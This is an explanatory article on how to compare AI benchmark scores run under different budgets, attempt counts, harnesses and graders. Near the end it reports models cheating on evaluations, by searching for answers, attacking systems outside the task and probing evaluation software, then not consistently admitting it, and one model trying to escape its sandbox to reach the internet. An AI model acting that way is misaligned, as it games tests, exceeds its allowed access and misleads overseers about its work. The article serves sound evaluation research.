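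*More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increases the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of another recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An increase of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

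Giving every model the same small budget of 2.5 million tokens made the comparison equal but understated the rate of progress, because the newest models could have made the best use of more tokens.

The figure of 14 hours is much less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the estimate lies beyond the range tested, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. AISI had said that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate comes from a penalized regression, which gives a finite answer even when a model hardly ever fails, so the choice of penalty probably affects the result.

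### When two capability curves cross

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, reports that success on AISI's cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. The score at one budget and the gain per tenfold increase are enough to describe such a curve.

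Suppose model A scores 40% at one million tokens and gains 5 points with each tenfold increase, while model B scores 30% and gains 12. With a budget of t million tokens, their scores are

A = 40 + 5 × log₁₀(t)

B = 30 + 12 × log₁₀(t)

The scores are equal when 7 × log₁₀(t) = 10, which gives t = 10^(10/7), or about 27 million tokens.

| Token budget | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
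| 10 million | 45% | 42% |
| 27 million | 47% | 47% |
| 100 million | 50% | 54% |

A is better at some budgets and B at others, so a ranking of the two needs a stated budget. The lines can't continue forever, because both would eventually pass 100%, and real curves flatten before that.

Extra compute also raises different models' scores at different rates. To gain 10 points, A needs 100 times as many tokens and B needs about 7 times as many. Suppose a leaderboard lists A's 45% at 10 million tokens next to B's 30% at one million. Adjusting B's score to 10 million tokens at A's rate of gain would raise it to 35%, 10 points behind A, while using B's own rate would raise it to 42%, only 3 points behind. The correct rate depends on B, so it can't be determined from anchor models.

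The crossing point is also hard to estimate, even with measurements of both models at several budgets. If B gained 10 points per tenfold increase in budget instead of 12, the curves would cross at 100 million tokens. If it gained 14, they would cross at 13 million. Evaluators should therefore report the range of budgets over which each model is clearly ahead, and treat the models as tied at budgets near the crossing.

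### Cutting a long run back to a smaller budget

A run's log usually records how many tokens the model had used when it reached a correct answer. An evaluator can use it to work out what the score would have been at any smaller budget:

score at budget t = (runs with a correct answer within t tokens) / (all runs)

McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way, so one set of long runs gave them a score at every budget up to the limit. For example, if a model succeeds in 45 of 100 runs with a limit of 10 million tokens, and 38 of those successes come within the first million, its score at one million is 38%. An evaluator can compare that with another model's published score at one million tokens without running either model again.

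A log that stops at one million tokens doesn't show what the model would have done next, so it can't be used to calculate a score at a larger budget. If two published scores have different budgets, the only safe adjustment is to rescore the longer run at the smaller budget. This requires the longer run's log, which developers seldom publish.

Cutting a run back to a smaller token budget can make a model's score too low if the model was given a larger limit during the run. Harnesses often show a model how many tokens it has left, as Epoch AI's does, and a model with plenty left may try several approaches before committing to one. With the smaller budget, it might have gone straight for an answer.

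Batting sides in cricket also pace themselves, and the method for adjusting targets after rain allows for this. Duckworth and Lewis, in *The Duckworth-Lewis Method (2001)*, describe a side that expects to bat for 50 overs but is stopped by rain after 40, having made 190 runs and lost seven wickets. The other side also gets 40 overs but knows this from the start. By the table then in use, the first side had used only 79.4% of a full innings' resources, while the second has 90.3%. The difference of 10.9% is worth about 24.5 runs in an average innings, so the second side's target is 215 instead of 191.

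AI evaluators can measure how pacing affects a model's score by rerunning a sample of tasks with the smaller compute limit announced in advance, then comparing the result with the score from cutting off the longer runs at that limit. If a model scores 42% when it is told the limit and 38% when its longer runs are cut off, pacing adds about 4 points for that model. Other models may pace their work differently.

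Stopping rules cause a similar problem. Epoch AI makes a model submit whatever it has when the budget runs out, and an unfinished patch sometimes passes the tests. A long run has no submission at the one-million mark unless the model happened to submit at that point. On coding tasks, the evaluator can save a copy of the project's files at that mark and grade it later.

### Runs stopped by the limit

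A run that hits its token limit normally counts as a failure. That is correct for measuring how well the model does within the limit, but not for measuring what the model can do, because some of those runs might have succeeded with more tokens.

If a run stops because it reaches its budget of one million tokens, it shows only that the model needed more than a million to solve the task, if it could solve it at all. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In a medical study that ends after five years, for example, researchers know only that the surviving patients lived for at least five years, so they don't record them as dying on the last day. A run in which the model submits a wrong answer with tokens to spare is an ordinary failure.

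The number of censored runs limits how much a score could rise. The figures below come from McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, which ended when the model succeeded, ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself. The last column gives the score if none or all of the runs that hit the limit would have succeeded with more tokens:

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped by the token limit | Possible score without a limit |
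| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.8% | 13.2% | 65.8% to 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 5.0% | 64.7% to 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 4.2% | 49.5% to 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 0.3% | 68.7% to 69.0% |

The SWE-Bench Pro score could hardly rise in this harness, but the Terminal-Bench score could rise by 13 points. These ranges depend on the harness, which stopped models that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Another harness might have helped some of those models make progress again.

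An evaluator can combine runs with different token limits by calculating the success rate in stages. Suppose a model makes 100 runs with a limit of one million tokens and 100 with a limit of 10 million, on similar tasks. In each group, the model succeeds in 40 runs within the first million tokens, gives up in 10 and is still working in 50. The runs with the lower limit end there, but 15 of the 50 unfinished runs in the other group succeed before they reach 10 million.

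Counting every unfinished run as a failure gives (40 + 55)/200 = 47.5%, which isn't the model's success rate at either budget. At a million tokens, 40% of runs have succeeded and 50% are still going. Of the long runs still going at that point, 15/50 = 30% later succeed, so the success rate at 10 million tokens is 40% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

This method assumes that runs that were stopped early would have done as well as the others if they had continued. The assumption fails if the evaluator gave harder tasks smaller budgets, or if the limit was in minutes and the model's servers were slowest on the hardest tasks. If every run stopped at one million tokens, no statistical method can determine the score at 10 million.

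Readers often can't tell how many runs were censored, or even what the limit was. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, launch announcements and leaderboards covering their benchmarks. Of these, 69% didn't state a token budget and 77% didn't state a time limit.

### Tokens, money and time

Two evaluators who report budgets in tokens may count those tokens differently. An agent re-reads its history at every step, so it soon reads far more tokens than it writes. If it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, it writes or receives 100,000 new tokens but re-reads about 5 million. A budget of 5 million tokens would stop this agent just before the end if it covered all tokens, but would hardly restrict it if it covered only new ones.

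Limits on the number of steps are hard to convert for the same reason. SWE-Bench Pro evaluators usually allow 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own logs that this fivefold range corresponds to 473,000 to 16 million tokens, a 34-fold range.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same text, an equal token budget gives that model about a sixth less text to work with. If scores rise 12 points per tenfold increase in tokens, this lowers the model's score by about 1 point. Confusing total tokens with new tokens, which differ by a factor of about 50 in the example above, would lower it by 20 points. So evaluators should settle which tokens the budget counts before they consider tokenizer differences.

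Many companies charge for reasoning tokens they don't show, so outsiders have to trust the company's count. A token from a large model also takes more compute than one from a small model, and companies rarely disclose how much more. Equal token budgets therefore aren't equal amounts of compute. They also don't produce equal amounts of work, because coding harnesses vary widely in how many tokens they use per solved task.

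Comparing models by dollar cost avoids some of these problems, because the bill covers hidden reasoning and re-reading at the company's rates. AISI reports that its cyber runs, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. However, prices include profit margins and discounts, and they change, so a comparison at equal cost may be out of date within months even if neither model has changed.

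Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator tries three budgets, with these made-up results:

| Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | 5% | $20 |
| $4 | 40% | $10 |
| $10 | 50% | $20 |

Cost per success is lowest at a middling budget, because a smaller one spends most of the money on runs that stop before they can succeed and a larger one spends it on runs that were never going to succeed. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in their own data. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a customer, but a safety evaluator who stopped there would miss the extra 10 points in the last row.

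Time matters most to someone waiting for an answer. But response time depends on how busy the servers are, so the same model can score differently on different days under the same time limit. Gupta and colleagues' runs without Terminal-Bench's time and memory limits suggest that a time limit can also lower one model's score much more than another's.

The right unit for a compute budget depends on what is being compared. Someone choosing a deployed system should compare cost and waiting time. Total tokens are a workable measure for comparing models in a common harness if the evaluator publishes separate counts for new text, re-read text and reasoning, so that others can convert the budget into other units.

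### One agent or several at an equal budget

In a multi-agent system, several copies of a model divide up a task and exchange messages. These systems often score higher than a single model, but they also tend to use more tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared the two with equal thinking budgets. They used questions from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks, which require linking several facts.

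They expected the single agent to win, based on a theorem from information theory called the data processing inequality. If C is everything the single agent can see and M is a set of messages written from C, then M can't contain more information about the answer Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I measures how much information one thing gives about another. The best possible answer based on C is therefore at least as good as the best possible answer based on M. But a real model may overlook or misread part of C, in which case well-organised messages could help.

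Tran and Kiela tested four models, Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. They compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner breaks the question into steps for different agents. In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. Averaged over all four models and both benchmarks, the scores were:

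| Thinking budget, in tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The curves cross between 100 and 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela discount the 100-token budget as too small for useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent leads debate by 3 points, but from 5,000 onwards it leads by less than 1 point. The results support the claim that a single agent usually matches or beats a multi-agent system on these questions, though at the larger budgets it only roughly matches debate.

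Another experiment replaced some of Qwen3's reasoning with random tokens to test what happens when a model can't make good use of its context. The single agent beat the sequential system 24.3% to 21.7% with 30% of the reasoning replaced, but lost 20.0% to 22.5% with 70% replaced.

The equal budgets capped thinking tokens, but the systems used different amounts. With a limit of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen3 used about 1,500 and scored 27.1% as a single agent, compared with about 4,500 and 24.4% in debate. This makes the single agent look more efficient, but it doesn't show how well it would have done if it had also used 4,500. The budget also excludes prompts and final answers. Multi-agent systems have more of both, so comparing total token use would probably favour the single agent further.

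Gemini's budgets were even less reliable, because Google treats the requested number as a guide. With a budget of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reported thinking as a single agent was 1,687 tokens, but its displayed reasoning was only about 359. With a budget of 100 tokens on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported thinking was 84 tokens as a single agent and 281 in the sequential system. The sequential system scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, and the extra thinking may explain part of that gap.

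The overall finding has exceptions at larger budgets too. On MuSiQue with a limit of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in debate and 41.9% as a plain single agent. A prompt that encouraged the single agent to think for longer raised its score to 45.5%, which is not significantly different from debate's score. On FRAMES with a limit of 500, the sequential system scored 66.0% and the plain single agent 60.0%, a statistically significant difference. Whether the sequential system used more compute depends on which token count is used. Google reported 354 thinking tokens for the sequential system and 494 for the single agent, but the sequential system displayed about 620 tokens of reasoning and the single agent 373.

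## Unequal numbers of attempts

A laboratory can also spend extra compute by running a model several times on each task. In one launch table, the model may get a single attempt at each task, while in another, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If evaluators have the result of every attempt, they can correct for this difference more accurately than for any other difference in test conditions.

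### Five ways to score repeated attempts

- Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the average success rate when the model tries each task once. It describes a user who asks once and accepts the result.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It describes work in which someone can check every attempt and keep a good one.
- pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts succeed. It describes work that has to go right every time.
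- A majority vote submits the answer that the most attempts agree on. Nobody needs to know the right answer, but the answers must be easy to match, as numbers are and software patches aren't.
- Best-of-n makes n attempts and lets a selector, such as another model, choose one to submit. The score belongs to the model and the selector together.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, along with the customer-service benchmark that HAL lists as TAU-bench. They argued that pass@k suits discovering solutions, whereas customer service needs consistency. However, a shop that wants to know what share of its customers will get good service still needs single-attempt accuracy, because each customer usually asks once. pass^k shows whether a repeated request will get the same treatment.

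The method used to choose among a model's attempts can matter more than the number of attempts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested an early OpenAI coding model on 164 short programming problems. It solved 37.7% in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the benchmark's own tests to choose an attempt, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt with the highest average probability under the model. Choosing by probability therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain achieved by choosing with the tests.

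### Calculating pass@k

To estimate pass@k, an evaluator makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. Chen and colleagues use the formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and average the result over all tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. The matching formula for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

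Suppose a model succeeds in four of ten attempts and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten. Twenty of them contain only failures and four contain only successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 20/120 = 83% and pass^3 is 4/120 = 3%.

The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 78% here, but its estimates are too low on average. If a model solves a task half the time, its true pass@2 is 75%. After two attempts, the shortcut gives 0% if both failed, 75% if one succeeded and 100% if both did. Those outcomes have probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, so the average estimate is 62.5%. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% for the same outcomes, so its average estimate is 75%.

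### Why an average score can't be converted

Suppose model A always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while model B solves every task half the time:

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3% |
| Majority vote of five | 50% | 50% to 84% |

B's result in a majority vote depends on how much its wrong answers agree. If they all agree, the vote doesn't help. If no two match, and the evaluator breaks ties at random, the right answer wins 84% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs the answers as well as the marks to convert a score to a majority vote.

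A model with a single-attempt score of 50% could have any pass@5 from 50% to 97%, and a model with a pass@5 of 80% could have a single-attempt score of 28% or 80%.

Real models fall between these extremes. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks in one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%, if every task had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks.

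The difference also matters to customers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that failures allow targeted fixes if they occur on a fixed set of tasks, but not if they are unpredictable. A company could avoid giving model A the tasks it can't do, but that precaution wouldn't work for model B.

### Converting with every attempt on record

The table shows made-up results for a model that made ten attempts at each of four tasks:

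| Successes in ten attempts | Single attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 40% | 83% | 3% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 37.5% | 53% | 26% |

If the developer had published only the pass@3 of 53% and a rival had published a single-attempt score, a reader could use these records to calculate the developer's single-attempt score of 37.5%. The calculation needs no anchor models or assumptions about how other models behave. A reader who had only the 37.5% average and treated all four tasks as equally hard would have calculated a pass@3 of 76% and a pass^3 of 5%, both far from the correct figures.

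Sampling error remains, and ten attempts aren't enough to estimate pass@20 without an assumption about tasks the model has never solved. The settings also have to match. Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a success. If a laboratory chose its temperature to maximise pass@100, the single-attempt score calculated from those runs would understate what the model could do in one attempt.

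More attempts also give a lenient grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 2% of them, and its errors are independent, a model that can't do a task has an 18% chance of passing it within ten attempts.

The main obstacle is that developers rarely publish the records. Princeton University's comment asks NIST to recommend reporting how results vary from run to run on each task.

### Golf's best eight rounds

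Golf has long compared players using only some of their scores. Players' handicap indexes determine how many strokes the weaker player receives in a match. The R&A's *Handicap Index Calculation* defines the index as the average of the best 8 scores from a player's last 20 rounds, adjusted for the difficulty of the course and the day's conditions.

A golfer's handicap index is meant to represent "demonstrated ability", so it reflects better play than the golfer's typical round. Sports Illustrated (2011) reported that under an older formula, based on the best 10 of 20 rounds, most golfers played to their index only about 20% of the time. This doesn't make a match unfair, because both players' indexes come from the same rule.

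Comparing one model's pass@5 with another's single-attempt score is unfair in the same way as calculating one golfer's handicap index from the best 8 of 20 rounds and another's from all 20. If a golfer's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 strokes, the best 8 of 20 are on average 3.7 strokes better than the golfer's mean.

Applying the same rule to every golfer still affects steady and erratic players differently. Selecting the best 8 rounds lowers the average by 2.8 strokes for a golfer with a standard deviation of 3, and by 4.6 for one with a standard deviation of 5. If the two have equal indexes, the steadier golfer is nearly 2 strokes better in a typical round. Gerratt, Buursma and Hartman cite earlier studies that found this advantage. Likewise, when two models have the same pass@5, the more consistent one will usually have the higher single-attempt accuracy.

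Changing the rule also doesn't affect everyone equally. When Australia began basing golf handicaps on a player's best 8 rounds instead of the best 10, all handicaps fell, but high ones fell further, according to Australian Golf Digest, so subtracting a fixed number wouldn't have converted the old handicaps into the new ones.

### Attempts with and without an outside grader

A model may get several chances within one run, and it matters whether anyone tells it that an answer is wrong. In their study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues gave models feedback on their answers in only half the runs (on HealthBench Hard, as a number of points). In the other half, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. The table shows how much the score rose between the first submission and the last useful one:

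| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 points | 16.0 points |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 points | 12.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |

Feedback significantly increased eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting with feedback doubled the score, but models needed 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain, mostly by making many short attempts at the answer. Someone with a hard academic question rarely has a grader who already knows the answer, so that score is a poor guide to ordinary use. A programmer can at least run tests, though not the hidden ones that determine a benchmark score.

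Even the runs without feedback had outside help, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user would have to choose one. Crediting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks, particularly HealthBench Hard, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept correct answers once they had them, but that can only be true of the last submission, since first submissions scored 12.7 points lower. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

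These results limit what an evaluator can recover from a log. The log of a run with feedback gives the model's exact first-submission score, because feedback starts only after that submission. An evaluator needs a new run to find out what the model would have submitted next without feedback, or whether it would have stopped at the right answer.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten independent runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. A task counted as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The last column gives the total budget, in tokens, at which the ten short runs overtook the long one:

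| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs overtake at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten short runs help only if each is long enough to finish the task. Finishing takes few tokens on HealthBench Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, where the model only writes an answer, and far more on a software project that it has to work through.

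The 28-point gain on HealthBench Hard is probably too high, because taking the best of ten attempts favours those that the grader scored too generously. The grader was a noisy language model, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 24 points. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are as often too low as too high, but they don't cancel out when only the best attempt counts. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, because in a check the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

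Newer models tended to gain less from parallel short runs on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the test had only twelve problems. An evaluator who used older models to estimate this gain would therefore overcorrect a newer model's score.

### Consistency across repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had survived a check for errors. They ran each task five times and calculated

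outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that the model always solves or always fails counts as 1, and one that it solves three times in five counts as 0.04. With only five runs, chance raises the result, and even model B from the earlier example would average 0.2.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, even though Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Their overall reliability score also covers robustness to faults and rewording, and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They used only one harness per benchmark, and another might give different results.

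Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, but the formula gives a perfect score even to a model that fails every time. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, avoids this problem by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. By that measure, model A scores 1, model B scores 0.25, and a model that never succeeds gets no score.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench Hard. This is compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' results, although the two seem to conflict, because McFadyen and colleagues left out tasks that a model had solved never or only once. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent by Rabanser and colleagues' formula, even though it has become more useful.

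Task length may also affect which model looks most dependable. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks, in two harnesses. Several models moved by more than one rank between tasks that take a person 5 to 30 minutes and tasks that take over two hours. Pass^k also differed systematically from the single-attempt rate raised to the power k, so consistency has to be measured with repeated runs.

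## Differences that change what is being tested

Correcting a score means estimating what a model would have scored under different test conditions. Three conditions have to hold for the estimate to mean anything:

- Both tests measure the same ability.
- Some models have run under both sets of conditions, which shows how much the conditions matter.
- The effect on those models carries over to the model that needs correcting.

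More runs can often fix a leaderboard that has too few shared models to link its results, or account for a harness that suits one model badly and so has an effect that doesn't carry over to others. If the two tests measure different abilities, more runs make the scores more precise but still not comparable.

### Wind, swimsuits and the Vienna marathon

A tailwind of 2.0 metres per second, the limit for records, saves elite male sprinters about 0.10 seconds over 100 metres and elite women about 0.12, according to published estimates. At the 2008 US Olympic trials, Tyson Gay won the 100 metres in 9.68 seconds, faster than the world record of 9.72, but with a tailwind of 4.1 metres per second. The win qualified him for the Olympic team, but the time didn't count as a record because of the wind. Published formulas convert it to a little under 9.9 seconds in still air.

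The conversion is reasonable because a sprint with a tailwind is still a sprint, and air resistance affects all runners in much the same way. World Athletics, the governing body, makes a similar adjustment in its world rankings, deducting points for a strong tailwind and adding them for a headwind. It doesn't adjust records, because a corrected time is an estimate and not a time that somebody ran.

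Swimming had a harder case in 2008 and 2009, when many swimmers wore long suits made partly or wholly of polyurethane, which helped them float higher and smoothed the shape of the body. They set 43 world records at the 2009 world championships alone. The governing body banned the suits from January 2010 but let the records stand, and some lasted more than fifteen years. The list of records doesn't correct those times, and a good correction would be hard to make because the benefit seems to have varied with the suit and the swimmer's build. A suit that holds a tired swimmer in position also does work the swimmer would otherwise have to do.

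In Vienna in October 2019, Eliud Kipchoge ran the marathon distance in 1:59:40, two minutes faster than his own world record at the time. Forty-one pacemakers took turns running in formation around him to reduce air resistance, a car projected the ideal pace onto the road, and helpers brought him drinks by bicycle. The time didn't count as a record because it wasn't an open race. But it showed that a person could run the distance in under two hours, and that conclusion holds without any adjustment for the help he had. It would be much harder to estimate what he would have run in an ordinary race that day, because no other runner attempted the full distance with that help.

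### When the harness does the work

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* offers a way to check whether a score measures a model's ability. The evaluator lists the decisions that the benchmark is meant to test, then checks that the harness leaves all of them to the model. If the harness makes any of them, the evaluator can either return those decisions to the model or relabel the score as a measure of the whole system.

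In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from a mock data service that returns errors, duplicates and misleading rows of totals. In the published version, the harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates, dropped the totals and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The grader was also faulty, because it checked only the form of a submission and gave invented records the same mark as correct ones.

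When the researchers left the decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 out of 1 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also tested each change separately on seven of the models, and neither was enough by itself to produce the spread. No formula could have recovered the spread from the original scores, because all seven models submitted identical data in the original harness.

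### Giving the model a computer

Code tools are a less clear-cut case, because the model decides what to do with them. In August 2026, the developer Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 a computer to play ARC-AGI-3 with. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes the setup from Berman's post on X. Opus 5 ran in Claude Code with one command for making moves, a log of the game so far and no internet connection. It won 24 of the 25 public games at the first attempt and scored 96.2%, at a total cost of $540.

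The official score was 30.2%, and the article attributes the entire 66-point gap to the computer. The comparison can't support that, because the official score comes from the semi-private games, in a harness that discards the model's private reasoning. The effort settings may also have differed, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short to run ARC-AGI-3 at any setting but "high".

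Berman's run of GPT-5.6 Sol gives a better idea of what the computer added. Sol scored 73.7% in the same setup, with Codex in place of Claude Code. It had scored 38.3% on the same public games with OpenAI's memory settings, which leaves a gap of about 35 points after allowing for memory. Some of that gap may not come from the computer, because Codex differs from OpenAI's test harness in more than its tools.

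Opus 5 may also have seen the public games before, since they had been public for four months when Anthropic released it. Phoenix says the model couldn't have looked up answers because the rules of each game were new. Kai, the AI assistant of the writer Daniel Miessler, accepts in *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (2026) that training on the games can't be ruled out. Kai reran Berman's setup on three games and won two, then won 18 of the 25 with its own prompt. It attributed all seven losses to the free sandbox's one-hour limit. The method therefore seems to work when others run it, but a rerun on the same games can't show whether the model had already seen them.

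Even with the same games, memory and effort, the two tests may not measure the same ability. Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, totalling about 12,700 lines. These included code to read the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and a working simulator in nine. A search function can try thousands of move sequences that a model without a computer would have to reason through, so part of the test has changed from planning to programming.

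However, a model with a computer must still explore the game and work out the rules before it can write a simulator, so the computer doesn't remove that part of the test. GPT-6 Astra also wrote code-like notes when it had no computer, using its own shorthand for objects, controls and planned moves. And *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may be using tools on its developer's servers, where ARC Prize can't see them, so the official runs may not be entirely tool-free.

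ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. In a maze game called tu93, Astra wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

An evaluator could run a dozen models with and without a computer and fit a line that predicts one score from the other. Educational testers distinguish this kind of prediction from a correction, which would work in both directions. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.6 across models. A model that is 2 standard deviations above average with a computer should be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 above average without one, give or take about 1.6. Predicting the score with a computer from that 1.2 gives 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, not the original 2.

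If both tests measured the same ability, the correlation would be close to 1 apart from sampling error. A low correlation doesn't prove that the abilities differ, because a harness that suits some models badly would also lower it. But either way, the line can't identify a model that is unusually good at working without a computer, which is what the official test is meant to do.

### Finding the answer instead of working it out

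An agent with web access may come across the benchmark it is being tested on. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak, from least to most severe: information about the benchmark, the context of a question, and the answer itself. On six public benchmarks, these leaks raised scores by up to 4%. A badly matched harness has a much larger effect, but leading models often differ by less than 4%.

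A deployed system can legitimately include a computer, but an agent might use it to find a benchmark's answers online. Customers benefit from the agent's ability to search the web, but nobody has posted the answers to their own questions, so the agent's score is too high whatever the comparison is meant to measure. If the developer publishes the agent's searches, an evaluator can find the affected questions. The searches don't show how the agent would have responded without the posted answers, so the evaluator has to block the pages containing them and run those questions again.

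Some models look for answers even when the rules forbid it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked for cheating on AISI's cyber tasks attempted it in some runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The rate varied between models but didn't clearly rise or fall with capability, so deducting the same amount from every score would be unfair.

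AISI used a language model to flag cheating attempts, and considers its rates a lower bound because the model may miss some. Asking the tested models about cheating is less reliable. They didn't consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also reads transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and to its knowledge none of those results includes a success achieved by undetected cheating.

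In Berman's test, Sol tried to escape the sandbox and reach the internet in 7 of its 25 sessions, and Opus 5 never did. If the sandbox had been connected to the internet, Sol's 73.7% might have included solutions it had looked up, while Opus 5's 96.2% would probably still have measured the same thing.

### Leaked examples and missing grades

The harness can also supply the answers. HAL withdrew a TAU-bench harness because its prompt contained examples from the test. An evaluator who knows which tasks leaked can instead drop them and rescore the rest, though this leaves a smaller test. The examples may still help on the remaining tasks by showing the model how to handle a booking, but worked examples in a prompt often do that, and the evaluator can use anchor models to estimate the effect. Withdrawing the harness is still the safer choice.

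*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports another fault on the same benchmark, unrelated to the models' answers. TAU-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, but HAL's general-purpose harness often closed conversations in a way that didn't count as an ending. Only about half of the conversations were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures.

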